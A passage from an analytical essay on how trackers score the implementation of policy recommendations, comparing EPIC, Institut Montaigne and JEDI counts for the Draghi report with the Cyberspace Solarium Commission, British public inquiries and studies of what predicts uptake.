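- He asked for another regulation, and the Commission published a strategy instead, which the researchers mark as partial. The weight is 3 and the credit is 1/6, because a strategy has only a third of a regulation's weight and partial implementation halves that.

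The weighted rate is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 7, or 36%. An unweighted average of the credits gives 50%, and counting only the finished recommendation gives 33%.

#### Where the two counts agree

The two think tanks' headline rates make their disagreement about what the EU has done look much larger than it is. The table compares Institut Montaigne's sorting of the recommendations with EPIC's in July 2026. It draws partly on *The Draghi report, two years on*, an article in which Díez Catalán, a Bank of Spain economist, gives his own views.

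| Status | Institut Montaigne, May 2026 | EPIC, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 18% | 16% |
| Partly implemented | 23% | 26% |
| In progress | 20% | 42% |
| No action | 39% | 17% |

In both counts, 41% of the recommendations are at least partly implemented. The lists and dates differ, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the difference between 15.7% and 30% comes mostly from the scoring rules. Giving EPIC's partly implemented recommendations half credit would raise its July rate from 15.7% to 28.5%.

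The two counts differ mainly in the lower half of the table. Institut Montaigne counts a law as in progress only once the Commission has formally proposed it, while EPIC accepts a political commitment. Many of the recommendations that EPIC counts as under way must therefore be "no action" in Institut Montaigne's count.

Institut Montaigne's weights also affect its 30% figure. The 18% of recommendations it marks as complete contribute only 12 points, because most were things the Commission could do alone. Proposals still under negotiation, which tend to be weightier laws, contribute 8 points. In *Draghi*, Chimits (2026), head of the institute's Europe programme, attributes two-thirds of the progress so far to the Commission acting within its own powers. Only 3% of the more ambitious reforms are complete.

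But a recommendation can be important without being legally difficult. A guideline on mergers could change European industry more than a regulation on some minor product, and it would still count for a third as much. EPIC counts all recommendations equally, which avoids ranking them but draws the complaint that it hides which ones matter. Nestoras (2025), in *The 11% that shook Brussels*, replied that the index is meant to guide a debate about priorities, not settle it. Nestoras, who founded EPIC, also defended its use of expert judgement, which it standardises through written coding rules and peer review, as political scientists do when they check whether governments have kept their election promises. This is a reasonable defence of the full list, but most people see only the percentage.

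### Two years after the Draghi report

*Två år efter Draghirapporten* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish news article, compares figures that several trackers published around the Draghi report's second anniversary in September 2026. The tracker run by the Joint European Disruptive Initiative (JEDI), a foundation that promotes European technology, differs from the others in following only the recommendations it considers most important. JEDI's *State of the European Union* (2025) gave an implementation rate of 14% for 20 key recommendations. A year later the foundation reported 26%, according to Vasques in *EU falls short on Draghi reform agenda, new report shows*.

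| Count | What it covers | Weights | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, complete only | 383 recommendations | Equal | July 2026 | 15.7% |
| EPIC, complete or partial | The same 383 | Equal | July 2026 | 41.3% |
| Institut Montaigne | 390 detailed recommendations | Legal difficulty | 1 May 2026 | 30% |
| JEDI | Key recommendations only | Its own scoring | September 2026 | 26% |

JEDI found that the EU had fully carried out none of the 30 policies JEDI now tracks, while EPIC counted about 60 complete recommendations. Both can be right, because the biggest reforms usually take the longest. The rise in JEDI's figure from 14% to 26% is harder to interpret, because its list had grown from 20 items to 30.

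Colliander also quotes the European Commission, which says that Draghi's most urgent recommendations directly inspired 90% of the flagship initiatives in its competitiveness plan. This is a share of the Commission's initiatives, not of Draghi's recommendations, so the Commission could reach 100% by announcing a single initiative taken from his report.

#### Whether progress is slow

The share of recommendations that EPIC rated complete rose by 3.9 percentage points between September 2025 and January 2026, but by only 0.6 points in the next six months, according to Xinhua's *Europe's drive for competitiveness gets tougher two years after Draghi report* (2026). The 0.6-point rise amounts to two of the 383 recommendations.

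The EU can still be roughly on schedule, because Draghi gave nearly all his recommendations a time horizon and put more than a third of them beyond three years. Institut Montaigne calculated that, if the EU kept to his timetable, the implementation rate by its own measure would be 10% after one year, 42% after two and 84% after four. A straight line between the first two figures gives about 31% at the date of the institute's count, when the actual rate was 30%. The institute expects 60% by the end of 2027, while the same method gives nearly 70%, so the EU would fall behind even on the institute's fairly optimistic forecast. Draghi's team had also agreed the time horizons with the Commission, which would have to do much of the work, so they were probably not very demanding.

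#### Raw materials and energy

Implementation rates for individual subjects differ widely from the average. By July 2026, according to Díez Catalán, the EU had implemented nearly 40% of Draghi's measures on critical raw materials, the minerals that industries such as batteries and electronics depend on. For energy, it had implemented one measure out of 83, or just over 1%. Díez Catalán had rated these as the two areas where reform would do most to transform the European economy.

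Scoring rules exaggerate this contrast too. EPIC counts about 17 more of the energy measures as partly implemented. Institut Montaigne, which also gives credit for formal proposals, reports rates of 19% for natural gas, 35% for electricity and 36% for energy measures that cut across both. JEDI puts energy and raw materials in a single category, which scores 35%, so the contrast doesn't appear in its results.

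An implementation rate measures how far policy matches the advice, not how far the advice caused the policy. Institut Montaigne's highest rate, 66%, is for its "priority actions" on raw materials, which it explains mostly carry out the Critical Raw Materials Act. The EU adopted that law in April 2024, five months before Draghi reported, so he was recommending something it had already decided to do. Draghi may therefore have made the least difference in the area with the highest rate.

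### A rate that went down

An implementation rate can fall over time. The best-documented case is the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same 2018 defence act as the AI commission. In March 2020 it made 82 recommendations on protecting the country from cyberattacks. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025), the latest edition of a yearly assessment, gives the status of all 82.

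| Status | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 22% | 30% | 40% | 48% | 35% |
| Nearing implementation | 13% | 28% | 28% | 32% | 34% |
| On track | 44% | 27% | 22% | 12% | 17% |
| Limited progress or significant barriers | 21% | 15% | 10% | 9% | 13% |

The number of implemented recommendations fell from 39 to 29 in a year, the first drop since the series began. One of the reversals concerned the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which pooled intelligence on cyberattacks. The Biden administration had re-established the center, but in August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would be closed. The White House also proposed cutting about a third of the workforce at the main federal cybersecurity agency, which the commission had wanted to strengthen.

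Ma and Montgomery count a recommendation as implemented once Congress has passed it into law, the president has issued an executive order or someone has taken other definitive action. Later administrations can reverse these decisions or withhold funding. Institut Montaigne uses a similar test, and marks a recommendation to create a fund as complete once the EU has adopted the law, regardless of how much money the fund receives. A tracker with such a rule may record a success that has little effect, and will not show if the effect disappears while the law remains.

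Congress never took up a recommendation to reopen the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science and technology until 1995. Congress still relies on its audit office and its research service instead, which Ma and Montgomery consider inadequate.

### Who keeps the score

Mark Montgomery, who helped write the Solarium assessment, was the commission's executive director. The project that produced the assessment describes its work as "assessing and advocating for" what the commission proposed. Most of those tracking Draghi's recommendations want them followed, though they don't work for him. Nestoras calls the report a promise to Europe's citizens. JEDI launched its tracker to put "factual & positive pressure on European policymakers", with a board of chief executives overseeing the analysis. Institut Montaigne considers the report the most authoritative plan for European competitiveness,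 and thanks the Commission official who coordinated it for contributing to the institute's study.

Supporters of a review can benefit from either a low or a high count, so their support does not bias it in a predictable direction. A low figure helps them press for more action, while a high one helps them show that the commission mattered. JEDI called its first figure of 14% "appalling". *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024) led with a figure of about 80% of the commission's recommendations, which matches the 48% implemented plus the 32% nearing implementation.

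The next edition contains a clearer error. It states that more than three-quarters of all 116 recommendations, including 34 from the commission's later papers, are implemented or nearly so, but its own chart shows 42 implemented and 37 nearing implementation, which is 68%. Readers can catch this because Ma and Montgomery publish their counts and explain their verdict on each recommendation.

Governments that mark their own work, as Britain's did with Clifford's AI plan, have a simpler motive to be generous. A legislature may also be judging its own record. In August 2026 the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* examined how the government had followed the commission's advice on intelligence, 22 years after the commission made its 41 recommendations. The committee assessed whether Congress had adopted, modified or declined each proposal.

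Even here the labels are generous. The committee lists the National Counterterrorism Center as adopted, and President Bush did set one up about a month after the commission reported. But it absorbed a centre that had existed for a year, and it never took on the full operational role the commission wanted. Under Institut Montaigne's rules, that would be a partial implementation. The committee also had an interest in the outcome, because another of the commission's main proposals was for Congress to reform its own oversight of intelligence.

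### Britain's public inquiries

The reports of 54 British public inquiries between 1990 and 2024 contained 3,175 recommendations, but nobody knows how many of them governments carried out. A department normally says which recommendations it accepts, but for most of this period no one had the job of checking whether it acted on them. In 2017 the Institute for Government found that parliamentary select committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries since 1990.

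In 2024 a House of Lords committee proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor what happens to recommendations. In 2025 the government promised to keep a public record of recommendations made since 2024 and its responses to them. This record should make future counts possible, but it leaves out nearly all of the 3,175 recommendations.

A single implementation rate for all the inquiries would be hard to interpret because some made far more recommendations than others. The average is 59 per inquiry, but Robert Francis made 290 in his 2013 report on poor care at Stafford Hospital. Two earlier inquiries, into children's heart surgery in Bristol and the murder of eight-year-old Victoria Climbié, made 198 and 108. These three account for nearly a fifth of the total. If every recommendation counted equally, Francis's report would affect the rate 29 times as much as the first report of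 the Covid-19 inquiry, which made ten. It would be fairer to calculate a rate for each inquiry and then average the rates.

One neglected recommendation can also matter more than dozens of completed ones. Six people died in a fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, in 2009. The coroner who investigated their deaths asked the government in 2013 to review its guidance on how fire spreads over the outside of buildings. The government had not finished the review by June 2017, when fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower and killed 72 people.

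### What predicts uptake

Tama's study of more than 50 American national security commissions is the best attempt to find out what makes governments follow advice. He judged how fully the government adopted each commission's main proposals and tested which features of a commission were associated with adoption. He also interviewed people involved, which helped him trace whether a reform came from the commission.

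Commissions had more effect if a crisis had prompted them, if the executive branch rather than Congress had appointed them, and if their mandate was narrow. A crisis makes inaction embarrassing. The Hart-Rudman commission's proposal, for example, was ignored at first but became popular after the September 2001 attacks. A cabinet secretary who appoints a panel can often carry out its advice without anyone else's approval. A panel with a narrow mandate upsets fewer agencies and has fewer things to get done.

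Tama's data cover so few commissions that they can show only fairly strong patterns, and the features overlap. The data also don't prove that commissions cause reform. A crisis can produce reform without a commission, but a dataset made up of commissions contains no such cases for comparison. Presidents and cabinet secretaries may also appoint panels mainly when they already want to act, as Gordon Brown did with the Wanless review, so the appointment could predict reform without causing it.

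#### Urgency in the Draghi figures

Díez Catalán asked a similar question about Draghi's recommendations, sorting 176 proposals into nine areas. For the areas with data, he compared progress with how transformative each area was and how politically feasible it had looked at the end of 2024. Neither factor explained the pace of progress. Analysts at the Elcano Royal Institute, a think tank in Madrid, had rated defence the hardest area to reform, but the share of defence measures at least partly implemented rose from 22% to 53% between September 2025 and July 2026. Colliander also used EPIC's data, but apparently grouped the measures differently, and reports a rise from 14.3% to 78.6%.

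A shortage of money does not explain why proposals were not carried out either, since 53% of the 176 need no new public investment, including every one on finance and competition. Díez Catalán concludes that reforms advance when leaders share a sense of urgency, as they did on defence because of Donald Trump's return to the White House. This fits Tama's finding about crises and the experience of the pandemic panels, whose advice governments mostly did not carry out except just after an outbreak.

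Energy fits less well. A war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices in 2026, and Xinhua reports that the EU's energy trade deficit reached €101 billion in the second quarter. Energy ought to count as urgent, yet the EU had completed only one of 83 energy measures. It may have been too soon, because an ordinary EU law takes 19 months on average from proposal to adoption. But it is easy to call a subject urgent after seeing that it progressed, so a fair test would need someone to rank the subjects by urgency beforehand.

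#### Good analysis and immediate influence

In *Caught Unawares* (1983), Martin Greenberger and colleagues examined 14 prominent American energy studies from the 1970s, a decade of oil shocks. They asked people involved in energy policy to rate the studies' analytical quality, the attention they had received and their influence. The studies rated highest for analytical quality had the least immediate influence.

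This is weaker evidence than it sounds. With 14 studies, chance could plausibly explain any negative rank correlation between quality and influence weaker than about −0.54. The raters already knew which studies had become famous, and some may have marked down a study because politicians had used it. Others had worked on energy policy throughout the decade and may have had their own studies to defend.

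The finding is still believable. Careful analysts tend to take longer and qualify their conclusions, while a politician in an oil crisis wants a clear message that week. The word "immediate" also matters. Federal policy took years to move towards what Resources for the Future had advised in 1979, so the implementation rate for that advice would have been low after twelve months.

### Uptake is not foresight

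Two of the conditions that help a commission get its recommendations carried out probably also make it worse at anticipating technological change. A commission appointed after a crisis will concentrate on the kind of event that has just happened, as planners did when they prepared for bird flu before the swine flu pandemic. A narrow mandate makes reform easier, but the disruption may come from outside that mandate. A minister may therefore have to accept a lower implementation rate to get a wider view.

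An implementation rate leaves out whatever a review missed because, like the success rates in audits of old forecasts, it covers only what the reviewers wrote down. The Solarium commission settled its original 82 recommendations more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. It later added some in separate papers, which most commissions do not do. Draghi's list is also fixed, although the problem it addresses has grown. According to Díez Catalán, the estimate of the extra investment Europe needs each year has risen from around €800 billion to €1.2 trillion, after defence was included.

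Governments sometimes act on bad forecasts. In the late 1970s American officials widely believed that natural gas was running out, and in 1978 Congress passed a law that largely barred new power stations from using it. Congress repealed the restrictions in 1987, and gas later became the country's largest source of electricity. Anyone tracking recommendations to save gas for more valuable uses would have recorded a success in 1978 and a reversal in 1987, although the reversal corrected the mistake.

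Reviewers can forecast correctly and still not get their proposals adopted, as happened to the automation commission of 1966. But Congress could have agreed with its whole forecast and still not wanted the guaranteed minimum income the commission proposed.

A low implementation rate can mean that an organisation avoided a mistake. France Télécom laid far fewer fibre lines in the 1990s than Théry had called for. A tracker would have recorded this as a failure to implement, but he had planned the network around ATM switching, which operators later replaced.
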